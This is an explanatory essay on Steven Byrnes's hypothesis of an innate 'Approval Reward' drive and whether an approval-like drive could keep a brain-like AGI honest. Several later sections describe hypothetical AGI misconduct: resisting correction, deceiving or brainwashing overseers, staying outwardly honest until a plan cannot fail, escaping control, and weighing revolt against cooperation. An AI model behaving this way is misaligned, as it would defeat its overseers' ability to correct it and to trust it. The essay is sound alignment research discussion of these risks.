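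Current-reward-function optimisation assumes that the agent plans using its reward function, whereas Byrnes's AGI plans using its learned value function. Byrnes's AGI might still leave its reward function alone, as Turner's trash collector leaves the button alone, but it might also resist correction, like the agent that avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues propose to prevent this resistance by making the agent ignore future changes to its goal when it plans, but a brain-like AGI would learn about its own future behaviour as part of its world model.

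## The human wish for approval as reward delivered by other people

Decoupled approval and MONA change how a learner uses its overseer's verdicts. Another approach is to study humans, who already get reward from other people's opinions and don't always cheat to get it. A child works for her mother's smile and a scientist for her colleagues' respect, yet many people are uneasy about praise they haven't earned, and behave decently even when nobody will ever know. Byrnes attributes much of this to a proposed innate drive he calls *Approval Reward*, which rewards a person for believing that people she cares about think well of her.

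### A circuit that could recognise approval

An innate drive for approval is hard to explain if, as Byrnes holds, the steering part of the brain can't read learned concepts. Suppose Jun tells a woman that Xiu finds her cute. She is pleased at once, but her genes could not have encoded anything about Xiu. If Jun had named someone else, her brain would have received almost the same kind of information, yet she might have felt differently. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes how inborn circuits could respond correctly in such cases.

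His proposal starts with crude inborn detectors. One in the brainstem responds to anything that scuttles like a spider by making the person tense. A learning circuit learns which thoughts tend to accompany this tension, so later she tenses up when someone tells her there is a spider behind her. Other detectors respond to faces, voices and eye contact. Learning also extends these responses from people she can see to people she is only thinking about.

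The brain must then detect what the other person feels. Another circuit can learn, from her long experience of her own pleasure, to recognise how her cortex represents it. Byrnes suggests that when she looks at Zoe, her attention leaves her own body for a fraction of a second, so any feeling her cortex represents at that moment is one she associates with Zoe. If Zoe seems happy, this circuit fires. Because the person detector is active too, the steering part can treat the signal as someone else's pleasure, without any concept of who Zoe is or why she's happy.

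Two more signals determine how rewarding this is. One records whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and the other is a brief burst of arousal that reflects how much is at stake. Byrnes gives no equation, but his description amounts roughly to

reward = F · A · P

Here F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, A is the strength of the arousal, and P is how pleased the other person seems (negative if displeased). Suppose a friendly boss seems mildly pleased, so F is 1 and P is 0.5. If talking to her is tense, with A at 0.8, the reward is 0.4. If a friendly neighbour seems equally pleased but A is only 0.2, the reward is 0.1. If a rival seems equally pleased, with F at −1 and A at 0.8, the reward is −0.4.

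The formula doesn't require the other person to be pleased with her in particular. Byrnes thinks the connection to her comes from timing. The circuit fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face her or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. Credit assignment therefore attaches much of the reward to being liked. *Social drives 1* (2025) and its sequels distinguish four kinds of reward from the same circuit.

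| | The other person is thinking about her | The other person is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval Reward: she wants to be liked | Sympathy Reward: she wants the friend to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants the enemy to suffer |

Compassion and the wish for approval can still differ in strength within one person. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly reacts to a voice across the room will get most of her reward when others are thinking about her, so she will care more about being liked than about other people's happiness.

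Byrnes once thought that approval was rewarding in proportion to how much one admires the person giving it. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake, which explains why a boss's approval can matter a lot to an employee who only mildly admires her. Admiration still tends to raise the stakes, because an admired person can crush one's self-esteem. Byrnes says his nine-year-old craves his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

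### Approval with nobody in the room

Learning lets a person fear a spider she can't see, and in Byrnes's account it also lets her enjoy approval she only imagines. Imagined approval is much weaker than the real kind, but she can have it whenever she likes. He guesses that a typical person might turn her attention to how she looks to others 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. After someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it, and he thinks this is because he imagines that reader enjoying each paragraph. His evidence here is introspection.

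The feeling doesn't stop immediately when a person knows that nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and staying nervous despite knowing the spider can't get out. Imagined approval may also be slow to wear off. An AGI that expects a button press and doesn't get one lowers its prediction, but a person who pictures a friend's admiration gets a little reward straight away from the prediction. If the learning circuit updates little during this imagining, as Byrnes suggests for mental images, nothing corrects the prediction until the person meets the friend.

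### Credit, status, norms and pride

Approval Reward makes people want credit for helping and dread blame for harm. It can make them sincerely helpful, but it can also lead them to sugar-coat bad news or pretend not to have noticed a problem. Because being liked in general is also rewarding, people seek *prestige*, or status that comes from admiration. Byrnes attributes *dominance*, or status that comes from fear, to a separate drive.

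People also follow norms to get approval, but only the norms of people who matter to them. A 13-year-old copies the clothes of 17-year-olds and may deliberately ignore the opinions of 40-year-olds. If her friends like baggy jeans, she feels a little pride when she wears a pair alone at home, because part of her is imagining what they would think.

Over time, other people's approval shapes which desires a person accepts as her own. Suppose she likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and make fun of readers, she will probably see walking as what she truly wants and reading as a bad habit to resist with willpower. Among bookish friends it would be the other way round.

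Pride also helps people carry out long plans. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes considers someone who saves for three months to buy a car. He thinks she usually feels proud of saving from the first day, and tells her friends about it or imagines doing so, even though she may seem to be accepting something unpleasant now for a reward later.

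One reader doubted that approval could explain why people punish others for breaking norms. The reader argued that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see the punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes agreed and proposed two stages. First, people get angry at those who make their lives worse, for reasons unrelated to approval. Everyone then learns that anger reveals what a person dislikes, and people can use anger to show their friends what they value. He hasn't worked out how the circuit that sorts friends from enemies would produce the initial anger.

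### Which parts are hypothesis

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of his account. He is sure of the inborn detectors and the learning that extends them, and feels good about the mechanism for reading other people's feelings, but he regards the specific circuit behind approval and compassion as speculative and oversimplified at best. Nobody has found the cells that would signal "friend", "enemy" or "I am thinking of a person". He guesses that the last group is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and suggests looking for it by tracing where the brain's face detector sends its output.

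In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that rats would free a trapped stranger if it belonged to a strain they had lived with, but generally not if the strain was unfamiliar. This fits a circuit that depends on friendship, but Byrnes points out that a simpler mechanism could explain the behavior, such as an inborn liking for the squeak of a happy rat. His account also predicts that thrill-seekers, who tend to have low arousal, will care more about status relative to compassion, though he hasn't checked this.

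His theory is also still changing. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier essay on the subject, saying that very little of it was still worth reading. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still says only that it sketches an answer.

### What experiments show

There is better evidence for the broader claim that approval acts as a reward. In 2008 Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato scanned the brains of 19 people in two experiments. In one, participants picked cards to win money. In the other, they read descriptions of themselves that they believed came from strangers. Winning money and reading flattering descriptions activated overlapping parts of the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward. But this overlap doesn't prove that the same cells respond to both, or that the response to praise is inborn.

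A 2010 study by the same researchers bears more directly on whether people behave well only for an audience. Participants chose between giving money to charity and keeping it. They gave more often when others were watching, so at least some of their generosity depended on the audience. Activity in part of the striatum before the choice was particularly high when they were about to donate in public or keep the money in private.

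Social media provides much larger samples. Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on several platforms. People tended to post sooner when they had recently received likes at a higher rate, as a learning model predicts, because waiting then means missing out on more likes. In an experiment with 176 people, the researchers varied the rate of likes and confirmed that it affected how soon people posted.

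William Brady and colleagues (2021) studied moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual feedback, she expressed about 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. In two experiments with 240 people, approval also increased outrage. But users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, responded less to feedback on their own tweets. They could apparently learn what their group approved of by watching others, much as a planning agent can use its knowledge of the world instead of waiting for a reward.

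These studies measure different things, and the term "social reward" covers many more. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 studies with 42,118 human participants and animal subjects and found no agreement on what makes a reward social. Researchers have used the term for smiles, attractive faces, praise, sharing with others and, in rodents, play and huddling. Human studies rely heavily on pictures, whereas animal studies use real encounters. Researchers even disagree about whether a social reward needs a sender who intends it for the receiver. The drive Byrnes describes depends on a person's belief that someone who matters to her is thinking well of her, so her response to a photograph of a smiling stranger is poor evidence for it. The study of flattering descriptions is better evidence, but it doesn't test whether admired people's opinions matter more.

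### Wanting to deserve it

Adam Smith distinguished getting approval from deserving it in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759. He wrote that people naturally want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", meaning worthy of love. He called these two wishes the love of praise and the love of praiseworthiness, and argued that the second does not come entirely from the first.

Smith's example is a woman who wears make-up. He thought compliments on her complexion should give her little pleasure, since they can only remind her how she would look without it. In his view, a person who wanted only approval would want to *seem* fit for society. To want to be fit for it, she must also want to deserve approval. The builder of an AGI whose reward depends on what its overseer notices has much the same worry, that the AGI may only want to seem well behaved.

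Smith thought people judge themselves by imagining an impartial spectator who sees their conduct as it really is. Approval Reward could explain how a brain does this. A student who copied her essay gets real praise from her teacher, but she feels ashamed when she imagines the teacher finding out, because the imagined teacher knows everything she knows. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes adds that the judge need not exist. Some people care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they can't bribe or brainwash. But people choose which judges to imagine, and they may choose lenient ones who excuse their conduct.

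Smith also noticed that certainty reduces the need for praise. He said mathematicians often care little how the public receives their discoveries because they can be sure they are right, while poets worry a great deal because they can't be sure their work is good.

Experiments on lying suggest that people have both of Smith's motives. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants, who reported something only they could observe, such as a die roll, and earned more for some answers than others. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. After running further experiments, the researchers concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The sums were mostly small, so the result is weaker evidence of what people would do for large ones.

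### Compared with a button

An overseer who presses a button delivers the reward directly, whereas a friend can only smile or frown, and the recipient's own brain produces the reward if she takes the smile as approval. Byrnes gives the example of an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult watches, says he still doesn't care, and walks away, and the boy beams and thanks him. The boy assumes that anyone would find the game as exciting as he does, so his brain rewards him for admiration the adult doesn't feel.

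| | Reward button | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the reward | The overseer | The person's own brain, responding to what others say and do |
| What it depends on | What the overseer thinks of the work | What the person believes others think of her, or would think |
| Whether deceit can earn it | Yes, in full, if the overseer doesn't notice | Yes, but the thought of discovery can spoil it |
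| How many people hold it | One, or a few keyholders | Everyone whose opinion matters to her |

Byrnes argues that if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would come to want people to notice it following them, rather than be proud of following them. It would still be ruthless underneath. The button's reward is behaviorist, whereas Approval Reward can respond to a person's thoughts, such as the thought that she is deceiving a friend.

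It is also harder to deceive many people than one. Suppose each person a liar deceives has an independent 5% chance of finding out. She then has a 95% chance of fooling one overseer, but only about a 36% chance of fooling all of 20 acquaintances. In real life her chances may be even lower, because people gossip. But she can leave friends who disapprove of her and find others who don't, while an AGI can't normally choose who holds its button.

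People who depend on an overseer who punishes harshly may act more like the robot. In 2011 Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared 84 three- and four-year-olds at two schools in West Africa. Teachers at one school beat, slapped or pinched children for offences as minor as forgetting a pencil, while teachers at the other used scoldings and time-outs. An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy, then left the room. Most children at both schools peeked. When asked, most of those from the harsh school lied, and significantly fewer from the other school did. The children from the harsh school were also better at keeping up the lie under further questioning.

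This fits the argument that punishment can teach concealment, but the researchers did not assign the children to schools at random, and the schools may differ in many ways besides punishment. The study also doesn't distinguish a weaker wish for approval from a greater fear of pain, since a child who would like to be honest may still lie to avoid a beating.

### Rival explanations

Approval tends to bring help, jobs and friends, so people may value it only for what it brings, as Wolfe's chimpanzees may have valued poker chips only for the grapes they brought. Stijovic and colleagues report that some researchers think social rewards get their value by serving needs such as food and shelter, while others think people are born liking happy faces and touch. If people value approval only as a means, it should lose its appeal when it can no longer bring them anything. But Smith pointed out that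 men have given their lives for fame they could not live to enjoy. That is hard to explain as a calculation of benefits, though a person who has learned to love praise could keep loving it out of habit.

In evolutionary psychologists' version of the argument, the benefits went to our ancestors. According to UCSB's page *Pride*, foragers' survival depended on how much their group valued them. Pride may therefore help the mind estimate an action's social consequences and weigh them against its direct payoff. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues (2017) tested this with 2,085 people in 16 countries, using 25 acts and traits. How proud people said each would make them closely matched how highly others in their country would value someone for it (an average correlation of 0.82). But Byrnes's account also predicts this match, since a person who gets reward from her friends' approval will be proud of what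 they admire.

Byrnes agrees that approval was useful to our ancestors. He thinks evolution made it rewarding in itself because people, especially children, are bad at working out what will benefit them later. People born unable to feel pain, for example, are often careless about injuries even though they know the consequences.

*The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* (Leary and Gabriel, 2022) treats being liked, conforming and achieving things as ways to gain acceptance. In Byrnes's account, a pleased reaction from someone important is rewarding in itself, whether or not it makes a person feel that she belongs. A test would have to separate the pleased reaction from the feeling of belonging, for example with praise from an admired stranger whom she will never meet again.

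On a more cynical theory, people mainly seek prestige and hide this from themselves. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that evolution favours self-deception because people deceive others better when they believe their own story. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson applied similar ideas to everyday behaviour in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). Someone may sincerely believe she tells the truth on principle, even though her honesty serves her reputation.

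Byrnes accepts that people seek prestige and engage in wishful thinking. But he doubts that evolution could build in a specific goal of status, or a specific blindness to it, because genes would have to pick out abstract concepts that the cortex learns only later. He also notes that people sometimes stand up for a principle when they expect everyone to scorn them. A defender of the prestige theory could answer that these people hope to impress someone else, or posterity, which makes the theory hard to refute. Byrnes's argument about genes depends on his disputed view that the cortex starts out blank, and he concedes that his theory and the prestige theory mostly predict the same behaviour.

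### Flattery, conformity and power

People like to be around those who approve of them, so a person who can choose her company may surround herself with flatterers. Her subordinates make this worse because they find an important person's approval especially rewarding. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt an unusually strong pull to please them.

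The wish for approval can also lead people in a group to repeat each other's mistakes. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students judged which of three lines matched another in length, after hearing actors all give the same wrong answer. The 123 students agreed with the actors in 36.8% of these rounds, though people working alone almost never got the answer wrong. Students who wrote their answers privately conformed much less. Many had evidently seen the right answer but didn't want to contradict the group.

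Some people seem to have little Approval Reward. Byrnes suggests that sociopaths of one common type have unusually low arousal. In the rough formula above, an A near zero removes the reward from approval and sympathy but does not affect hunger. Such a person could still seek approval when it is useful. Byrnes thinks this explains why, as the psychologist Martha Stout observed, sociopaths readily appeal for pity, something most people find embarrassing to do.

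Power can weaken a person's wish for approval. Anyone can avoid feeling disapproval by ignoring critics, deciding that they don't matter, treating them as enemies, or imagining that they are pleased. A powerful person can do this more easily, and can also dismiss or silence the critics. If each of 20 people independently has a 5% chance of exposing her lie, frightening 19 of them into silence raises her chance of getting away with it from about 36% to 95%.

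Byrnes hasn't decided how much people's good behavior depends on the possibility of disapproval from others. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, which might stop happening if getting caught became unthinkable. The pessimist adds that people tend to start behaving badly or irrationally both when they are isolated and when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist replies that pride in one's virtues doesn't depend on getting caught, and cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee still had colleagues and voters whose disapproval could hurt him, so his record can't show how he would have behaved without them.

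## Whether an approval drive would hold in an AGI

Builders can't expect an AGI to develop a human-like approval drive by itself. Language models show some of the same behaviour because they learn from human writing. But Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that an AGI built on reinforcement learning would lack this drive, which he calls Approval Reward, unless its programmers wrote it into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Even if they managed it, the drive might not hold, because people feel it among others about as powerful as themselves and an AGI might have no equals.

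### What would replace the button

A reward button delivers reward when the overseer presses it, whereas an approval drive would have to deliver reward when the AGI has the thought that someone thinks well of it. Suppose two AGIs send the overseer the same accurate report. One is thinking that she will be glad to know the truth, and the other that the report will make her easier to fool next week. She would press the button for both. To reward only the first, the reward function would need access to the AGI's thoughts and a way to interpret them.

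In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes divides the work into three parts. The first is to find the AGI's concepts of human feelings. Programmers could let the AGI watch many videos of people, then search its world model for the patterns that stand for pleasure or disgust, and label them. Or they could give the AGI feelings of its own and let another circuit learn to recognise them, as he thinks happens in the brain. He leans towards the first method. Both would be easier with a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has.

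The AGI also has to be thinking about a person's feelings at the moment the reward function checks. To encourage this, Byrnes would copy the brain by giving the AGI built-in detectors for things like faces and speech, and a small reward for paying attention to people.

Finally, the AGI needs to meet people who react to it. It could learn sympathy from videos, because it can see that a stranger is in pain, but nobody in a video is thinking about the AGI. So it would have to talk to people, solve problems for them and hear them say "great!" This closely resembles a reward button, except that the reward would depend on what the AGI believes the person feels, and could later come from imagining that person's reaction.

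The builder could also leave out the nastier human drives. The rough formula for social reward includes a friend-or-enemy term, F, and keeping F always positive would remove any pleasure in an enemy's suffering. Byrnes thinks such an AGI could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But in his theory people recognise others' feelings partly by having the same feelings themselves, so an AGI that never felt spite might misread people who do.

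Nobody can yet test an approval drive on the intended learner because, as Byrnes writes in *My AGI safety research*, the brain's main learning algorithm is still unknown. The labels would also have to be extremely reliable. An AGI that considered one plan per second would consider about 31.5 million a year. If the reward function wrongly favoured one plan in a million, it would favour about 32 bad plans a year, and a planner that looks for high scores would tend to pick them.

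### A judge inside the planner

Byrnes thinks human pride shows how approval could guide an AGI without giving it a reason to deceive anyone. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* starts from a comparison by the alignment researcher Abram Demski: an agent that optimises its current reward function has no reason to rewrite that function, and an agent that judges plans by what its overseer thinks of them *now* likewise has no reason to brainwash her, because she would hate the idea.

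Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who greatly admires an honest man called Hugh. Alex badly wants Hugh's approval and could probably get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The real Hugh would be pleased if the trick worked, but when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan therefore feels bad, and Alex probably drops it. Byrnes adds that Alex might go ahead anyway if he had strong enough reasons.

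A real overseer couldn't inspect every plan an AGI considers, so the AGI would need a learned stand-in for her. Byrnes cites two problems with this that Demski raised. The stand-in might diverge from the real overseer, and it might lack the information needed to evaluate some plans, such as one to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a made-up phrase for physics that no overseer has heard of. Christiano's original answer, as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes it, was to use the rating the overseer would give if she had assistants, hindsight and powerful computers. Byrnes doubts that the algorithms meant to achieve this would work very well.

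A commenter asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted from what is good, since a fictional judge never objects. The commenter also doubted that imagined approval drives people's most important work, because philosophers and strategists seem to want approval from living people. Byrnes replied that he has no plan for aligning AGI and isn't claiming that most people act like Alex. He said he needs only to show that some people sometimes follow their self-image when they are confident that nobody will find out, because that proves a brain can do it.

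### Whether pride survives great power

Byrnes was long undecided about whether such motives would survive in an AGI far more powerful than people. The pessimist in his 2026 dialogue thinks approval mainly makes people cooperate when they can catch and shame one another. An AGI that wanted admiration and had no equals could brainwash humans into adoring fans, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more. It could also plan lies so well that the idea of getting caught would no longer make sense to it.

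The optimist accepts that some of the desires that come from Approval Reward are like this, but says that it also produces pride in one's own conduct. Suppose a lie would gain the liar g. She has a probability p of getting caught, which would cost her S in shame, and the thought of lying costs her k whether or not anyone finds out. She lies if

g > p · S + k

The table shows the right-hand side of this inequality when S is 20. If g is 1, she lies only when the figure is below 1.

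| Chance of getting caught | No private shame (k = 0) | Some private shame (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

In the middle column, she is honest only while someone might catch her, as the pessimist fears. In the last column, she is honest at any level of power if g stays small. But a powerful AGI could gain far more from a lie than a person could. If it would gain 1,000 by deceiving people, a private penalty of 1.5 won't stop it, so its shame would have to grow with the seriousness of the betrayal.

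Byrnes's best evidence for k is introspection. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he is hardly bothered by annoying people in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares about being honest and correct, and that fear of exposure is a side effect. A commenter suggested a more cynical reading, in which being right feels good partly because people expect their peers to eventually agree with them. Byrnes's two observations can't rule this out, but they do count against the simplest version of the pessimist's view, that he only wants to please the person in front of him.

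The optimist also cites people who care how a cartoon character would judge them, which gives them no reason to seize power. The pessimist answers that some fans write stories in which their hero praises them. The optimist calls this very uncommon, but it could be a bigger problem for an AGI that can edit its own memory and make its imagined judge as lenient as it likes. The example does show that the judge needn't be present. But anyone who cares about a cartoon character's opinion has also spent years among real people, so it doesn't show whether the learner needs contact with real people too.

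Rulers are the closest human comparison, but they don't settle the question either. Lee Kuan Yew, the optimist's example, never had unchecked power. Many rulers who behaved terribly had less to fear from others, but ruthless people may be more likely to seize power, so these cases don't show that power destroyed a conscience the rulers once had. Even an absolute ruler can't rewrite what everyone else feels, which is the power that worries the pessimist most.

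To decide between the two sides, we would need to know whether k stays the same as p falls to zero, and whether it lasts through long isolation. A builder could give copies of an AGI different beliefs about their chances of getting caught, much as Højmark and colleagues gave language models different beliefs about their grader, and compare how often the copies lie. If a copy stopped lying only when it thought someone might check, the pessimist would be right about that AGI. If a copy stayed honest even when told that no one would check, the result would be harder to interpret, because the copy might suspect a test. A very cautious AGI would also look honest until it had a plan that couldn't fail, and Byrnes warns that such caution is quite different from kindness.

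His own conclusion is that pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only if it arises in the right way.

### Two ways to become proud of honesty

Byrnes illustrates these two ways with Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On what Byrnes calls the *person-first* path, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire wine connoisseurs, so Bob becomes one. On the *desire-first* path, Bob simply loves wine. He comes to admire other people who love it, and then feels proud of being someone they would admire.

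The person-first path usefully lets the builder choose whose approval the AGI cares about, but she can't easily control how the AGI gets that approval. If it wants Hugh's approval, Hugh will sometimes approve of it for being honest and sometimes for seeming honest, and these occasions have only his approval in common. As with rules against misleading people, Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest.

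Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first path. If the AGI innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things, it might come to admire people who are clear and truthful, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes explains his own scrupulous honesty this way. He is unsure how the last step works in the brain. He used to attribute it to a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes, but a clever AGI would soon correct a false belief, so he now suspects some kind of cross-talk between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. The approach depends on this unexplained step, because any capable agent wants to avoid being confused itself, and that alone gives it no reason to tell other people the truth.

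Byrnes admits he may like the idea partly because it is familiar. His pessimist calls it a Rube Goldberg machine and doubts it would keep working in an AGI that can modify itself and invent new technologies. His optimist hopes it only looks complicated because nobody has yet found the simpler principle behind it.

### Whose approval counts

People extend their social feelings to some creatures and not to others. If an AGI felt about people as most of us feel about bacteria, its approval drive wouldn't make it care about our approval. If it felt the same concern for teddy bears as for people, it might spend resources on them that people needed. Byrnes suggests tuning its detectors to respond only to humans and leaving people to decide how it should treat animals. Even with such detectors, an AGI might learn to stop feeling sympathy when it becomes unpleasant, as people often do.

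Concern can also fade with distance. A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* imagined an AGI devoted to national security that cares less about people the further they are from its own group. Someone ten times as far away would count for a hundredth as much if concern falls with the square of the distance, or a ten-thousandth if it falls with the fourth power.

An AGI might also recognise us as people and still not care what we think. One reader compared this to our attitude to birds: we accept that they have preferences, but we don't care what they think of our lunch. Another worried that copies of an AGI would seek one another's approval instead of ours, and that their values would then drift together. Byrnes agrees that this needs discussion, but thinks the discussion can't make much progress without a detailed design, because programmers would have ways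 to intervene that have no equivalent in a brain.

One such intervention is choosing whose approval the AGI seeks. Byrnes points out that programmers could do this with a program that recognises particular people in video, whereas parents can't stop their teenagers from picking terrible idols. But whoever chooses these people would have great influence over the AGI's conscience. The reader who mentioned birds at first liked the idea that an AGI's values could change along with humanity's, since nobody today would want one still loyal to the colonial values of the 1600s, but feared that it would also inherit the failings of human approval, such as capture by powerful groups, polarisation, and majorities that endorse evil norms. Having the AGI seek approval from more people would make capture harder but wouldn't correct an error that most of them share.

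### Pride against the desire for outcomes

Byrnes would give an AGI sympathy as well as the wish for approval. Sympathy has its own danger, because an AGI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He relies on the AGI's pride and its respect for people's wishes to prevent this.

Suppose the AGI scores a plan by multiplying the pleasure it would create by a sympathy weight w and then subtracting the shame. A plan to drug 100 people against their will creates 100 units of pleasure and 30 of shame, so the AGI rejects it if w is below 0.3. Byrnes's optimist argues that some weight must work, because sympathy leads to forced drugging when it is overwhelming and has no effect when it is negligible. But the right weight may change with the number of people affected. At a weight of 0.1, drugging 100 people scores −20. Drugging 1,000 people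 scores +70 if the shame is still 30, and −200 if the shame grows in proportion to the number of victims. An AGI that could affect billions of people would need shame that grows in this way.

The AGI might also reach the same result slowly, without doing anything shameful. It could offer the drug to the dying, then to people in despair, and then to anyone who asked, with public opinion shifting a little each time. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes worries that the desire for an outcome will eventually override pride in this way, because pride depends on human norms and the AGI can change them.

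Byrnes looked for a definition of manipulation that would rule this out and found none he could use. One stopgap in the literature is to penalise an AGI for any change it makes to what a person wants, but telling someone a true fact can also change what they want. Another idea is an AGI that informs people without caring what they conclude. Byrnes rejects it because he doesn't think anyone can explain something new and difficult well without caring whether the listener understands. He also expects the distinction between advice and manipulation to make less sense to an AGI the better it can predict people, since it would see that all their choices have causes.

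The optimist replies that a far-sighted AGI would notice that it was gradually changing human culture and be ashamed of that too. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AGI could plan ahead. It might see its life as a story in which it treats people well now and also helps bring about a good future. Byrnes now thinks it was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, though he still considers it a possible cause of failure. The optimist's reply works only if the AGI's standards stay fixed while everyone else's change.

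### Correction by real people

Keeping those standards fixed would stop the AGI from unlearning them, but they might not cover new kinds of behavior. Suppose the thought of stealing from the overseer brings the AGI an imagined disapproval of −1. It steals, she doesn't notice, and she is as friendly as ever. If the AGI keeps learning from her reactions at a learning rate of 0.5, three such thefts weaken the disapproval to −0.125. A more capable AGI could do worse by arranging for people to smile at whatever it did, and those smiles would then train its conscience. Switching off this learning, an option already raised for the hidden button, would keep the disapproval at −1, but only for what the AGI understood as theft at the time. It might later invent ways of taking things that don't resemble theft.

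Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" and finds both options intuitively unacceptable. The pessimist believes this dilemma is the underlying reason people go wrong without occasional contact with others who might catch them. The optimist hopes the need for contact depends on some setting in the brain that a programmer could change.

If forced to choose, Byrnes mostly favours letting the AGI keep learning, as humans do, and trusting it to protect the values it considers important. But Approval Reward may weaken that protection. If a person's friends and idols admire people who change their minds, she is happy to change hers. An AGI with the same drive would be easier to correct, but also easier to lead astray.

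### The AGI Byrnes would build

Byrnes tentatively chooses what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to books and websites, and would work out what people should do about even more powerful AI and explain it to them. It would take pride in being right and clear, and would keep arguing when it thought its listeners were mistaken. He imagines that one group already has a ruthless brain-like AGI and others are probably no more than a year or two behind, so it is too late for a treaty. He says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he likes the alternatives even less.

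Byrnes expects even a helpful assistant, which seems safer, to flatter people if it wants their immediate approval and to brainwash them if it wants their eventual approval. Pride in being helpful wouldn't stop the flattery, because most people don't consider someone who refuses to drop an argument helpful. An AGI that dealt with the danger by itself wouldn't have to convince anyone, but it would probably escape human control, and its idea of a good future would have to be exactly right.

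Byrnes's preferred AGI could fail simply because people don't believe its warnings. It might earn their trust through accurate forecasts or mathematical proofs. Being very persuasive would also help, but would make any mistake in its values far more dangerous. It must care enough about the future to work on the right problem, but not so much that it acts without permission. Byrnes thinks this balance is possible because some people seem to have it, although none of them has had an AGI's opportunities.

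One critic in the comments preferred an AGI that avoids risk and works for small, reliable payments, as Forethought proposes. Byrnes considered such an AGI advising people on how to stop a hostile one. If a revolt would succeed half the time, honest advice is a worse choice for the AGI than revolt unless people are more likely than not to follow it. The critic conceded this flaw but suggested letting the AGI act without having to persuade anyone. Byrnes answered that it would then have no need to revolt, because it could just leave. The critic disagreed, arguing that an AGI able to pay itself would always find cooperation at least as safe as revolt.

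Byrnes next wants to study why people's temperaments differ, such as why some people care about the truth and others say whatever will please. He thinks much of the difference comes from innate drives that vary in strength, which would correspond to settings in an AGI's reward function. One reader who had looked into the research warned him that little of it links personality to genes or the brain, and that he might find nothing.
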